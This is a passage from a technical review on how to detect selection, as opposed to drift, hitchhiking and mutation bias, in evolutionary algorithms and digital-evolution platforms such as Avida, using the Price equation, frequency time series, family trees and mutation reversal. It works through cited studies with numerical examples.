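For example, three programs with 10, 20 and 30 instructions leave 0, 1 and 2 offspring. Their mean length is 20. Perfect copies would have lengths of 20, 30 and 30, with a mean of 26.7, so the covariance is 6.7. If mutation deletes six instructions from one of the longest program's offspring, the transmission term is −2, and the mean rises by only 4.7.

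The equation also works for traits that a candidate either has or lacks. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, describes the usual method of coding the trait as 1 or 0, so that its mean is the share of candidates that have it. Selection can also remove both extremes of a trait without changing its mean. Fitness may then have zero covariance with the trait, but it has a negative covariance with the trait's squared distance from the mean.

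Since the equation follows from definitions, it holds for any trait in any run. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that the equation's value is in defining selection precisely, and that it isn't meant to predict evolution.

The covariance between a trait and relative fitness equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to relative fitness against the trait. Once every candidate has the trait, its variance is zero, so the covariance is also zero, however useful the trait is. If every robot in the final population hops, a researcher can't tell from that population whether hopping helped, and has to go back to the generations in which hopping was spreading.

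### Expected and realised offspring

The covariance uses the number of offspring that each parent actually left, which depends partly on luck. Queller notes in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (2017) that biologists usually treat the covariance as the effect of selection, although it technically includes drift. Gardner removes the luck by replacing each parent's actual number of offspring with its expected number, which is the average over every possible outcome. In an evolutionary algorithm, the expected number follows from the scores and the rule for choosing parents.

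Consider four candidates in binary tournaments. To fill each place in the next generation, the program draws two candidates at random, possibly the same one twice, and copies the one with the higher score. The best candidate wins unless both draws miss it, so its chance of winning is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16. Over four tournaments it can expect 4 × 7/16 = 1.75 offspring. The same reasoning gives the other expected numbers in the table. Suppose the best and the worst candidates have a certain trait, and the four candidates actually leave 3, 0, 1 and 0 offspring:

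| Candidate | Has the trait | Expected offspring | Realised offspring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | 1.75 | 3 | +1.25 |
| Second | No | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Third | No | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Worst | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Candidates with and without the trait both average one expected offspring each, so the expected covariance is zero. But three of the four actual offspring have the trait, so its share has risen from 50% to 75% by chance alone. The realised covariance is 0.25, all of it from the last column. Each tournament is equally likely to produce an offspring with the trait or without it, so the share reaches 75% or more about 31% of the time.

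In general, the realised covariance is the expected covariance plus the covariance between the trait and the differences in the last column. A researcher can calculate the last two covariances and the transmission term in every generation, then add each up over the run. The totals show how much of the trait's rise came from differences in expected offspring, how much from luck, and how much from mutation and crossover.

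However, luck in one generation can create selection in the next. In the example, the new population has three copies of the best candidate and one of the third. The third now wins only if both draws pick it, which has a probability of 1/16, so the expected share of the trait rises from 75% to about 94% even if the trait does nothing. The trait hitchhikes on whatever makes the best candidate good. Using expected offspring removes the luck of the draw from each generation, but the remaining covariance measures selection *of* the trait, which may or may not be selection *for* it.

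The scores may also partly reflect luck. In the cellular automaton experiment, for example, a rule could score well because it was tested on easy starting rows. If the researcher calculates expected offspring from the recorded scores, the fitness estimate will include this luck. Scoring the same rules again on many new starting rows would reduce the error.

*A stochastic version of the Price equation* (Rice, 2008) shows that expected offspring can replace realised offspring if the size of the next generation and the changes in transmission are fixed. Otherwise, chance can push a trait in a consistent direction. In one of the paper's examples, one individual leaves 0 or 1 offspring and another leaves 1 or 2, with equal probability. The second type's share rises by 7/24 on average, compared with 6/24 in an infinitely large population that starts with equal numbers of both. Chance also tends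 to favour types whose number of offspring varies less. These effects matter more in artificial worlds such as Geb, where the number of agents changes, than in most genetic algorithms, where it is constant.

### Separating selection from mutation and crossover

The transmission term measures variation bias, but it also contains relative fitness, so it too could have been different if everyone had reproduced equally. For this reason, Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the covariance doesn't isolate the difference selection makes, even when "selection" means only selection of a trait.

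In a population of two 64-bit strings, one has 60 ones and the other has 32. Their expected numbers of offspring are 1.5 and 0.5, and mutation flips each bit with probability 0.005. On average, the first string's offspring lose 0.28 ones because most of its bits are ones, while the second string's offspring lose none. The covariance between offspring number and number of ones is 7 and the transmission term is −0.21, so the mean number of ones should rise by 6.79. With equal reproduction it would fall by 0.14. Selection therefore adds 6.93, slightly less than the covariance. This gap would be larger if mutation or crossover did more damage to the fittest candidates.

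*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) uses a version of the equation that gives the difference of 6.93 directly. In this version, the offspring's mean trait value equals the mean expected if all parents reproduced equally, plus the covariance between the parents' relative fitness and their *offspring's* trait values. The first term is in effect a one-generation control without selection, starting from the real population. Okasha and Otsuka arrive at the same covariance by asking what would have happened without differences in fitness.

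To use this version, a researcher needs to know what kind of offspring each individual would tend to have, including individuals that had none. In an algorithm, the researcher can measure this for the childless individuals by copying and mutating them after the run. Okasha and Otsuka regard the offspring that childless individuals would tend to have as unobservable, which is true in nature.

Altenberg was mainly interested in whether a genetic algorithm searches well. He applied the equation to different measurements of the same population. If the trait is the presence of a pattern of bits, the result is John Holland's Schema Theorem, which is roughly the claim that patterns with above-average fitness become more common. Altenberg argued that this theorem does not explain why genetic algorithms work, as researchers had often thought it did. His example was a problem in which one string has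 a high score and all others share the same low score. Once the population contains the good string, selection spreads the patterns in it, but a new string with one of those patterns is no more likely to be good than any other. A pattern can therefore spread by selection without helping the algorithm find anything better.

Altenberg instead measured search quality with a trait that is 1 if a candidate's fitness exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. The equation then gives the change in the share of candidates above that threshold. The algorithm can beat random search only if the operators on average turn parents into better offspring than random sampling would find, or if fitter parents have a large enough advantage in producing such offspring.

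### When an average of zero is misleading

In *Looking Under the EA Hood with Price's Equation*, Bassett, Potter and De Jong used an extended form of the equation with a separate transmission term for each operator. They tracked the score itself as the trait. Their test problem, the Schwefel function, has 30 variables and many peaks, with the second-highest peak far from the highest. In each generation, 500 parents produced 1,000 offspring by crossover and mutation. They compared two kinds of mutation over 100 runs each. Both added random amounts to every variable, but one kept the typical size of the changes fixed and the other let it adapt during the run.

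Both versions appeared to reach the best solution consistently, and the fixed version reached it sooner. In that version, the average effects of crossover and mutation on the score were close to zero, so selection seemed to account for all the improvement, although it can only act on the candidates that the operators produce. An operator that makes half the offspring much better and the other half much worse has an average effect of zero but still creates large differences for selection to act on.

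The researchers therefore also plotted the standard deviation of each operator's effect. In the early generations, crossover changed scores by widely varying amounts, while fixed mutation hardly changed them. The researchers concluded that crossover did most of the exploring. Adaptive mutation was harmful on average, and when it was used, the effects of crossover varied widely until about generation 50. The researchers suggest that crossover was repairing the damage from mutation during that time. The plots fit this explanation, but turning off crossover or limiting the damage from mutation would test it better.

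A trait's transmission term can be zero even when mutation supplied every instance of it. This happens with hopping, for example, if mutation adds a hop to as many robots as it removes one from. A later paper, *Applying Price's Equation to Survival Selection* by Bassett, Potter and De Jong, addresses a related limitation, which is that the equation describes averages, while people who use these algorithms usually care about the best candidates. The paper proposes applying the equation to algorithms that select which candidates survive, so that it follows the upper end of the population.

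### Three traits in Avida

In *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami used the Price equation to study whether selection acts on the amount of information in a genome. They worked with Avida, a platform in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations, such as AND and OR, received extra processing power, which let them copy themselves faster. The researchers followed three traits, each for 14,000 generations.

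For the information experiment, the population had 400 programs of exactly 100 instructions each. An instruction can be any of 26 kinds. To measure a program's information, the researchers tried all the alternatives at each position and counted how many left its fitness at least as high. If νᵢ is the number of kinds that work at position *i*, then

information = 100 − Σ log₂₆ νᵢ.

The formula adds 0 for a position where any instruction works and 1 where only one does. The first program had about 15 units, because 15 of its instructions copied the program and the other 85 were inert. Even though the formula ignores interactions between positions, it required 2,600 fitness tests for each program, or more than 10 billion in a run.

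Average information rose during the run, with some declines. The covariance between information and fitness was positive on average, meaning that selection increased information, and the transmission term was negative because mutation destroyed it. The researchers call the separation between the two terms the "Price equation gap" and treat it as a sign of how strongly selection acts on a trait.

The second trait, program length, was measured in a separate population of 1,400 in which mutations could insert and delete instructions. Shorter programs are less exposed to harmful mutations, while longer ones have more room for new functions, so selection could act in either direction. Length fell at first and later rose from time to time. Averaged over the run, the covariance was slightly negative and the transmission term slightly positive, though both differed significantly from zero. Averaging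 probably hid some of the selection, because selection acted in opposite directions at different times.

The third trait was a neutral marker, a feature chosen because it should have no effect on fitness. It was the difference in frequency between two Avida instructions, nop-A and nop-B, which do nothing by themselves. The researchers measured it in the same run as information and found no gap. They avoided a third such instruction, nop-C, because it filled all 85 inert positions in the first program, and selection would reduce that number as useful code replaced them. The chosen marker may not be perfectly neutral either, since nop-A and nop-B can modify other instructions or label parts of the code.

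A neutral marker has an advantage over the no-selection controls in the previous section because it is in the same run as the trait of interest, so a few very successful parents affect both. Many markers would be better than one, because a researcher could then see how often a neutral trait's covariance with fitness is as large as that of the trait under study. To compare traits fairly, the researcher should divide each covariance by that trait's standard deviation. Otherwise a trait that varies more, or is measured in smaller units, may seem to be under stronger selection.

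If a trait's average is changing, biased mutation can create a gap without selection. If the average is stable, the two terms cancel, and the gap is just twice the size of the covariance. In the length experiment, insertions occurred at a rate of 0.01 per genome per generation and deletions at 0.001. If each changes the length by one instruction, mutation alone would add 0.009 instructions per generation, or 126 over the run. The transmission term would then be positive and the covariance would average about zero, which would produce a small gap. The relevant evidence of selection on length is therefore the experiment's slightly negative covariance.

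The covariances in these experiments also include luck, because the researchers used the number of offspring each individual actually had. Much of that luck should cancel out over 14,000 generations, but the effects of hitchhiking may not. Successive generations are also closely related, so they provide much less evidence than 14,000 independent observations would. Several separate runs would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

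### Could something else explain the link?

Mirmomeni and colleagues go further and conclude that information causes fitness. They accept that a third variable might cause high fitness, but say it could not also cause high information. The ability to perform one of the nine rewarded operations is a counterexample, because it can cause both. Suppose a mutation enables a program to perform AND. The program gets more processing power and leaves more offspring. Some of its instructions also become necessary for AND, so changing them now reduces fitness, and the program's measured information rises.

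Two programs can perform the same operations at the same speed but differ in how many of their instructions must not change. If one has 40 such instructions and the other, written less robustly, has 60, the second has more information by this measure. But at the experiment's mutation rate of 0.015 per instruction, the first leaves about a third more undamaged offspring, so selection favors the program with less information.

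Selection for the rewarded operations would still very likely increase information in a fixed environment, since a program has to encode whatever it does. The experiment is good evidence of selection of information, but it doesn't establish selection for information. Comparing programs that have the same abilities but different amounts of information would be a way to test for that.

A covariance can also fail to show a trait's real effect on fitness when selection on another trait cancels it, as in Sober's example of disease and predators. Okasha and Otsuka recommend stating a causal model first, then using the covariance to estimate a quantity in that model. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reaches a similar conclusion about a broader family of equations that split a change into parts. These equations describe the change exactly, but interpreting them causally requires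 further assumptions.

### Selection gradients

*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced the usual method for dealing with correlated traits, a multiple regression that predicts relative fitness from all the measured traits together. Each trait's coefficient, called its selection gradient (β), estimates how much relative fitness changes when that trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same. According to *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023), the 1983 paper prompted many field studies.

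With two traits, the covariance between the first trait and relative fitness is

β₁ Var(z₁) + β₂ Cov(z₁, z₂).

The covariance between a trait and relative fitness combines direct selection on that trait with the effect of selection on a correlated trait. Suppose robots vary in stride and hop, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If the other trait stays fixed, one more unit of stride raises relative fitness by 0.2, and one more unit of hop lowers it by 0.1. The covariance between hop and relative fitness is then −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.06. Robots with bigger hops therefore tend to leave more offspring, even though a bigger hop directly lowers fitness. Regressing relative fitness on both traits would recover the selection gradients of 0.2 for stride and −0.1 for hop.

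These estimates are easier to make in an evolutionary algorithm because the researcher can study thousands of candidates and use their expected number of offspring, which removes the effect of chance in selection. But the traits must vary separately to some extent. If every robot with a long stride had an equally large hop, the researcher couldn't use regression to tell which trait affected fitness.

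Adding more traits to a regression can also hide a real effect. On the Royal Road, the harmful zeros were common in strings that had completed the first two blocks, so the regression needs to include those two blocks. If it also includes whether the block containing the zeros is complete, the harm from the zeros disappears from their gradient, because two strings with the same completed blocks have the same score, however many zeros are in the rest. The researcher needs some idea of how the traits affect one another before deciding which to include.

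The method can't correct for an unmeasured cause. Suppose fitness depends on how firmly a robot pushes off the ground, and stride and hop have no effect on it. One more unit of push raises relative fitness by 0.2. Push has a correlation of 0.5 with stride and 0.8 with hop, and stride and hop have a correlation of 0.4. A researcher who measures only stride and hop would find gradients of about 0.04 for stride and 0.14 for hop, when both should be zero. Studying more robots would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

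McGuigan (2011) describes a version of this problem in biology. Organisms with an extreme value of some trait may also carry more mutations that harm them in other ways. They leave fewer offspring, so selection seems to favour an intermediate value even if the trait itself has no effect on fitness. The same could happen with evolved programs. If crossover breaks some programs and also gives them unusual lengths, programs of average length will leave more offspring, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that selection favours average length.

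In *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, a reply to Okasha and Otsuka, Glymour (2026) objects that they first present the Price equation as applying to cases where hidden common causes make the effects impossible to estimate, and then leave those causes out for simplicity. Researchers can often get around this problem in evolved programs. A researcher who suspects that hopping has no effect of its own can edit the controller to remove the hop, keep the push and the stride, and score the robot again.

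## Signatures in frequencies, genomes and family trees

A researcher who no longer has a working simulator can't edit a robot and score it again, but may still have the run's records of how common each trait was, what the genomes contained, and which robots descended from which. Selection leaves patterns in all of these records, but other processes can leave very similar ones.

### Testing a trait's rise against drift

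If only drift affects a trait, its share of the population is expected to stay the same from one generation to the next, and every rise or fall is luck. Under steady selection it tends to keep moving in one direction. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, turned this difference into the frequency increment test. For each pair of successive records, the researcher calculates

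Y = (new share − old share) / √(2 × old share × (1 − old share) × generations between records).

The division corrects for the fact that drift has more effect over longer gaps and on traits with a share near one half. Under drift, the values of Y have an average of about zero, so a standard *t*-test can check whether their average is too far from zero to be luck. Here are two invented records:

| Generation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | *p*-value |
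|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 20% | 30% | 28% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 0.04 |
| Erratic rise | 20% | 45% | 30% | 55% | 40% | 70% | 0.34 |

Both traits rise from 20% to 70%. The large swings in the second record suggest that drift is strong, so its net rise of 50 percentage points isn't surprising. The test estimates the strength of drift from the record itself, so it requires at least three time points but not the population size.

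Researchers can also calculate how probable the whole record is. In the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of drift, each of the *N* members of a new generation independently draws a parent from the previous one. If a share *x* of the population has the trait, and the trait gives an advantage *s*, the probability that a given parent has the trait is x(1 + s)/(1 + xs). The researcher uses this to calculate the probability of each recorded step, multiplies these probabilities together, and finds the *s* that makes the record most probable. The researcher then compares that probability with the one for *s* = 0.

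The usual way of turning this comparison into a *p*-value assumes a lot of data. Feder and colleagues found that with few time points and an unknown population size, this method could reject drift 50 times as often as it should at strict thresholds. They recommend simulating drift many times to see how large the ratio of the two probabilities gets by chance. In their main simulations, the frequency increment test had a false positive rate of about 3.7% to 5% when the target was 5%.

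Selection is also harder to detect when the population size is unknown. Nené, Mustonen and Illingworth (2016), in *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis*, estimated population size from simulated trajectories, assuming that drift was the only cause of change. When they added selection at 1% or 10% of the sites, the estimates came out too low, because the effects of selection counted as extra drift. A researcher who used these estimates to test for selection would tend to miss it.

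In an evolutionary algorithm, the researcher knows the population size, but uneven family sizes can make drift stronger than expected for that size. The researcher can measure this drift using neutral markers in the same run. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies with Multiple Independent Reference Loci* (Nishino, 2013) uses neutral markers this way to correct the frequency increment test for changes in population size.

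### Records that are too sparse or too smooth

In simulations with 10,000 individuals, Feder and colleagues could detect moderate selection, with *N* times *s* above about 10. Their power to detect selection fell when it was very strong, because the trait took over early and the later records contained no information. Evolutionary algorithms often select strongly, so they can have the same problem. A trait that gives its owners 50% more offspring rises from 1% to 95% of the population in about 19 generations, so a log saved every 50 generations could miss the whole rise.

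Selection can also change direction. If hopping helps weak robots early in a run and hinders strong ones later, the share of robots that hop will rise and then fall, and the average change may be close to zero. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) shows that the test classifies such a record as drift.

They also examined how the result depends on the way the data are divided into time periods. They took 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as *sneaked* and *snuck*, and divided 200 years of text in 13 different ways. In most divisions, about three to seven verbs seemed to be under selection, but not always the same ones. *Sneak* passed the test in almost every division with periods of varying length, but in none with periods of fixed length.

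When Karjus and colleagues simulated pure drift, grouping the generations increased the number of false positives. One reason is that averaging a randomly drifting frequency over long blocks of generations gives neighbouring changes in the averages a correlation of about 1/4. In a long record, this correlation alone would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%. Using single generations, at intervals chosen in advance, avoids the problem.

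Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, trained a neural network to recognise selection in simulated records, half with selection and half without. Grouping affected the network much less than it affected the frequency increment test. But each training example followed only one trait, so the network could not learn to recognise hitchhiking.

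### A neutral trait in a winning genome

The frequency increment test assumes that the trait is independent of everything else under selection. In an algorithm without crossover, every trait is tied to the rest of its genome. A neutral trait's apparent advantage is then

(advantage of the useful trait) × (its share among carriers of the neutral trait − its share among the others).

Suppose a better stride gives robots 5% more offspring. All the robots with this stride hop, and so do 20% of the rest, although hopping itself has no effect on the number of offspring. When 10% of the population has the stride, hoppers leave 1.8% more offspring than the others. When 80% has it, they leave 4.8% more. The share of robots that hop rises steadily, and with enough data the test will reject drift, because there is selection of hopping even though there is no selection for it.

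The change from 1.8% to 4.8% also means a single estimate of *s* can be misleading. Partly for this reason, *Longitudinal linked-read sequencing reveals ecological and evolutionary responses of a human gut microbiome during antibiotic treatment* allows the estimated advantage to vary over time.

Linkage can also hide a real advantage. Feder and colleagues tested mutations in viruses that had evolved at high temperatures. Most of the mutations were probably beneficial, but only one gave a significant result. The samples contained ten viruses at most, and some of the mutations became rarer, presumably because viruses with better mutations outcompeted their carriers.

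A neutral trait can keep becoming more common even when no useful mutation is spreading. If hoppers happen to have fewer harmful mutations than other robots, they will become more common until that difference disappears. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* rejects this explanation for its findings, partly because the effect lasts only about 10 to 20 generations and the study covers hundreds. The explanation would be harder to rule out in a run of 50 generations.

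### Changes that a lineage keeps

Biologists also look for selection by comparing two kinds of genetic change. A gene specifies a protein's amino acids through three-letter codons, and several codons can stand for the same amino acid. So some changes to the DNA, called synonymous, leave the protein the same, while nonsynonymous changes alter it. The rate *k*ₐ is the number of nonsynonymous changes that a lineage has kept, divided by the number of places where such a change could occur, and *k*ₛ is the same rate for synonymous changes.

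If neither synonymous changes nor changes to the protein affect fitness, *k*ₐ/*k*ₛ should be about 1. Selection against harmful changes lowers the ratio, and selection for useful ones raises it.

Computer programs have no codons, so a researcher has to decide what counts as synonymous. One option is to count any change that leaves the score the same, such as replacing *x* + 0 with *x* − 0. Suppose the log records 6,000 births in which mutation changed the score and 4,000 in which it didn't, and the line of descent to the final program contains 30 score-changing mutations and 100 synonymous ones. Using births as the measure of opportunity, *k*ₐ is 30/6,000 = 0.005 and *k*ₛ is 100/4,000 = 0.025, so the ratio *k*ₐ/*k*ₛ is 0.2.

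In 2008, researchers brought a version of this ratio into genetic programming to measure the speed of evolution, which improvements in fitness may not capture precisely. They defined this speed by the rate at which the population accepts effective genetic changes, and studied how four major settings of the algorithm affected it. The measure reflected the evolution underlying changes in fitness and gave some insight into which settings speed up evolution.

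The ratio is less informative about whether selection favoured anything, because it averages over good and bad changes. Suppose 90% of nonsynonymous changes are fatal, 9% are neutral and 1% have a 5% advantage. In a population of 100, that advantage makes a change about 9.5 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. The ratio is then 0.09 + 0.01 × 9.5, or about 0.19, even though just over half of the nonsynonymous changes that took over were beneficial. If instead 10.5% have the advantage and the rest are fatal, the ratio is almost exactly 1, as it would be with no selection at all.

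Noisy scores can produce a ratio above 1 even when evolution isn't finding improvements. If each program gets its own random test cases, a change that makes no real difference will often alter the score, so it counts as nonsynonymous. Programs with lucky scores leave more offspring, so their changes spread more often than truly synonymous ones.

Whether a change is neutral also depends on the rest of the program. Mutations can accumulate in a branch that never runs, and all of them count as synonymous. If a later mutation makes the branch run, they start to affect the score but are still counted as neutral. And if useless code protects programs during crossover, selection would favour some of the changes that add it. This would raise *k*ₛ and lower the ratio, even with no change in the nonsynonymous mutations.

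To test whether a trait such as a loop was selected, a researcher can check whether its code changed less than the rest of the program. Uneven variation can also produce this pattern. In a program that forms a full binary tree, about half the nodes are at the tips and only one is at the root. If crossover picks nodes at random, it will rarely replace the root. Code there can survive for a long time simply because few changes reach it, so it is important to count the opportunities for change as well as the changes.

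### The shape of the family tree

When selection is strong, a population soon descends from a few recent winners, and older branches of its family tree die out faster than they would if parents were chosen at random. The shape of the tree might therefore show how strong selection was.

Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, tested this on populations of 32,768 individuals over 262,144 generations. Each genome was a single number, and higher numbers were fitter. Parents normally had to win a tournament of two. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each condition 50 times. The "weak selection" condition used tournaments of one, so parents were chosen at random. Other conditions used tournaments of four, divided the population among 1,024 islands with a little migration,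 or gave it four niches, with no competition between members of different niches.

The table shows how three measures differed from their values in the normal runs. Imbalance is how unevenly the tree's branches divide. Pairwise distance is the average number of branching points between two living members. Distinctiveness is roughly how much of a member's history the others do not share.

| Measure | Random parents | Tournaments of four | Islands | Four niches |
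|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Pairwise distance | Lower | Lower | Lower | No clear change |
| Distinctiveness | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Random choice of parents and division into islands changed all three measures in the same directions. A researcher who didn't know about the islands could therefore conclude that selection was weaker than it was. Imbalance fell under every condition, including both stronger and weaker selection, so a researcher can't use it to identify the cause. A fourth measure, the sum of the pairwise distances, rose in some conditions where the average fell. Every tree had the same number of living members, so the sum and the average should have moved together. The mismatch suggests that they were calculated from different distances.

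The effects were often weaker in Avida. The researchers strengthened selection there indirectly, by letting parents survive longer, and this had no significant effect on any of the measures. Some effects changed direction when the researchers tracked genotypes in the tree instead of individuals. Moreno and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a straightforward way to tell the causes apart. Most of their comparisons also require a set of normal runs as a baseline.

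A temporary fall in population size can also look like selection, because all later systems descend from the few that survived it. The log should show when the population fell.

Very large simulations may have to reconstruct the family tree because recording every birth would take too much memory. In one method, each genome carries a list of random tags and adds a new one every generation. Two individuals' lists match up to about the point where their ancestries split. Discarding some tags saves memory but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Moreno and colleagues measured its error on a scale where identical trees score 0 and random ones 0.75. With 435 tags per genome, the average error was below 0.01 in every condition. With 68 tags, it was below 0.12, but the worst tree had an error of 0.45. Keeping 435 tags was usually enough to recover the effects seen in the true trees. When reconstruction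 errors biased a measure, they lowered it.

Even a perfect tree measure describes the whole population rather than a single trait. To study a trait such as hopping, a researcher could find every place in the tree where it arose and compare each hopping branch with its closest non-hopping relative. If hopping arose 12 times and the hopping branch left more descendants in 11 cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If each branch had an even chance of leaving more descendants, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. One lucky genome couldn't explain the result either, because hopping arose in different genomes. The comparison has to include hopping branches that died out. Counting only origins among the ancestors of the final population would make hopping seem more successful than it was.

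### Lineages that last

Another way to use a family tree is to ignore individuals that left no lasting descendants. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues do this with a persistence filter in *The MODES Toolbox*. They label every individual at some moment, pass the labels on to offspring, and after *t* generations consider only the original individuals whose labels remain.

The toolbox then measures four things about these individuals. Change is the number of genomes that were not in the previous filtered set, and novelty is the number that have never been in any earlier one. Complexity is the largest number of sites that affect fitness in any one genome. Ecology measures diversity and is higher when different genotypes are about equally common. Before comparing genomes, the toolbox removes sites that have no effect on fitness.

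The filter is easier to use than a neutral shadow because it doesn't require a second population or a way to turn selection off, but it removes less of the effect of chance. A short filter mainly removes harmful mutants, which die out quickly. Removing neutral ones takes much longer because, without selection, a population of *N* takes about 2*N* generations on average to descend from a single member. Dolson and colleagues often set *t* equal to the population size. Under drift alone, about 2.4 lineages would still survive a filter of that length on average. Doubling the length would only reduce this to about 1.4, since at least one lineage always survives unless the whole population dies out.

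Selection makes lineages disappear faster, so the filter works better in most real runs. But in one set of experiments with 20-bit genomes, only runs with a high mutation rate reliably kept producing novelty until the end. The researchers attribute this to drift keeping new lineages alive for longer than *t*. They see letting some drift through the filter as mostly an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution, but it also makes selection harder to establish. Hitchhiking traits also pass the filter if their genomes have lasting descendants.

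### Driven and passive trends

In 1994, McShea proposed three tests for telling driven trends from passive ones. The rise of brain complexity from near its minimum in Polyworld's control runs is an example of a passive trend. McShea calls a trend driven if increases are more likely than decreases throughout the range, whatever the reason, so biased mutation can produce a driven trend without selection.

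The first test uses the smallest value in the population. In a passive trend, some members should stay near the minimum while others spread upwards. In a driven trend, the smallest value should rise as well. Yaeger and colleagues object that it doesn't always rise, because selection can favour greater size among large organisms without removing small ones if the two don't compete. They note that McShea had also found a much slower rise in the minimum in a model where change occurred only when a lineage branched.

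In an evolutionary algorithm, the test can fail in the other direction, because the minimum length can rise without selection or any bias in mutation. Drift alone can leave a whole population descended from one program of 40 instructions. If mutation changes lengths only slightly, all the very short programs will then have disappeared.

The subclade test uses a group of relatives far from the minimum. If the whole population has a long tail of high values only because of the minimum, this group should be spread evenly around its average. If the group also has a long upper tail, the trend is probably driven. But mutations that multiply a trait can also produce such a tail. Suppose a mutation is equally likely to double a program's length or halve it. After two mutations, descendants of a program with 64 instructions have lengths of 16, 64 or 256, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The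 average rises to 100 without selection or a nearby minimum. Comparing the logarithms of the lengths removes this effect.

The third test compares ancestors with their descendants, again far from the minimum, and counts increases and decreases. In an evolutionary run, we can count them across all births to see whether mutation is biased, and along the line of descent to see which changes lasted. Suppose a run has no crossover and mutation lengthens programs as often as it shortens them, but the line of descent has 30 increases and 10 decreases. Without selection, the changes along that line would be a random sample of the mutations, and an imbalance at least this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 450 runs.

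This is good evidence that selection favored longer programs, but they may have spread because of what the added instructions did rather than because of their length.

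## Removing a trait and reversing its mutations

If a run favoured longer programs, a researcher can delete the added instructions and see what the program can no longer do. Researchers can test any part of an evolved system this way, by removing it or changing it back to what it was before a particular mutation. One of the most detailed experiments of this kind used Avida, the platform on which Mirmomeni and colleagues measured selection on information.

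### Avida and the EQU function

Organisms in Avida are self-copying programs built from 26 kinds of instruction. They live on a grid of limited size, where each new organism overwrites a neighbour or its parent. Organisms can earn extra processing time, which serves as energy in Avida, by performing calculations.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded organisms for performing nine logic functions. For most of them, an organism has to read two 32-bit strings and output exactly the right third string. For NAND, the output has a 0 wherever both inputs have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. For EQU, short for "equals", the output has a 1 wherever the inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ.

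The only logic instruction in Avida is nand, so organisms have to build the other functions by combining nands with instructions that store and move data. EQU needs at least five nands, more than any other function, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing a function multiplies the organism's energy supply, but only once in its lifetime. The multiplier is 2 for NAND, 4 for AND and 32 for EQU.

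Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. This program could not perform any logic function, and no single mutation would have enabled it to. The logic function EQU still evolved in 23 of 50 runs.

### Steps on the winning line

The researchers took the most common genotype at the end of one of these runs and traced its line of descent back to the first program. They counted a step whenever an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. There were 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

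They then measured how fast each genotype in the lineage could copy itself. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. About 60% of the changes that led to EQU gave no advantage when they arose. Of the 233 later steps, 73% gave no advantage.

Few new mutations in Avida are beneficial, so 45 out of 111 is a high proportion, and selection clearly affected the line as a whole. But a mutation could be on the line without having helped any of its carriers. Only 13 of the 45 beneficial steps added a logic function, and six of those exchanged simpler functions for more complex ones.

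In *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) argue that the harmful steps are less surprising than they may seem. Drift will spread some harmful mutations in a population of only 3,600, and hitchhiking will spread others because Avida organisms reproduce without crossover. Fifteen of the 18 harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and Lenski and colleagues agree that these may have been hitchhikers.

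Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One made copying less efficient, and the next mutation in the lineage repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms had the resulting genotype, but one of them produced the offspring that first performed EQU.

### Passenger or prerequisite?

The mutation at step 110 might have been a passenger that happened to be in the genome when EQU appeared, or EQU might have depended on it. To find out, the researchers took the first organism that could perform EQU and reversed only that mutation. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so EQU had depended on the mutation.

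The first mutation was very harmful by itself but very useful in combination with the second. It removed NAND, and losing that reward halved the organism's energy supply. The mutation at step 111 then added EQU but destroyed AND, so the change in rewards multiplied the supply by 32/4 = 8. After both mutations, the organism had four times as much energy as its grandparent.

The researchers repeated the test in the other runs that evolved EQU. In five of the 23 runs, including the one examined in detail, the last step before EQU was a harmful mutation. Reversing that mutation eliminated EQU in three runs but not in the other two, where the mutation was a passenger that EQU did not depend on.

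Barton and Zuidema estimate how often such pairs of mutations should arise. Suppose a harmful mutation occurs at rate µ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. The mutation lasts for about 1/*s* generations, during which a second mutation that makes it useful can occur at rate µ₂. The pair therefore arises at a rate of about µ₁µ₂/*s*.

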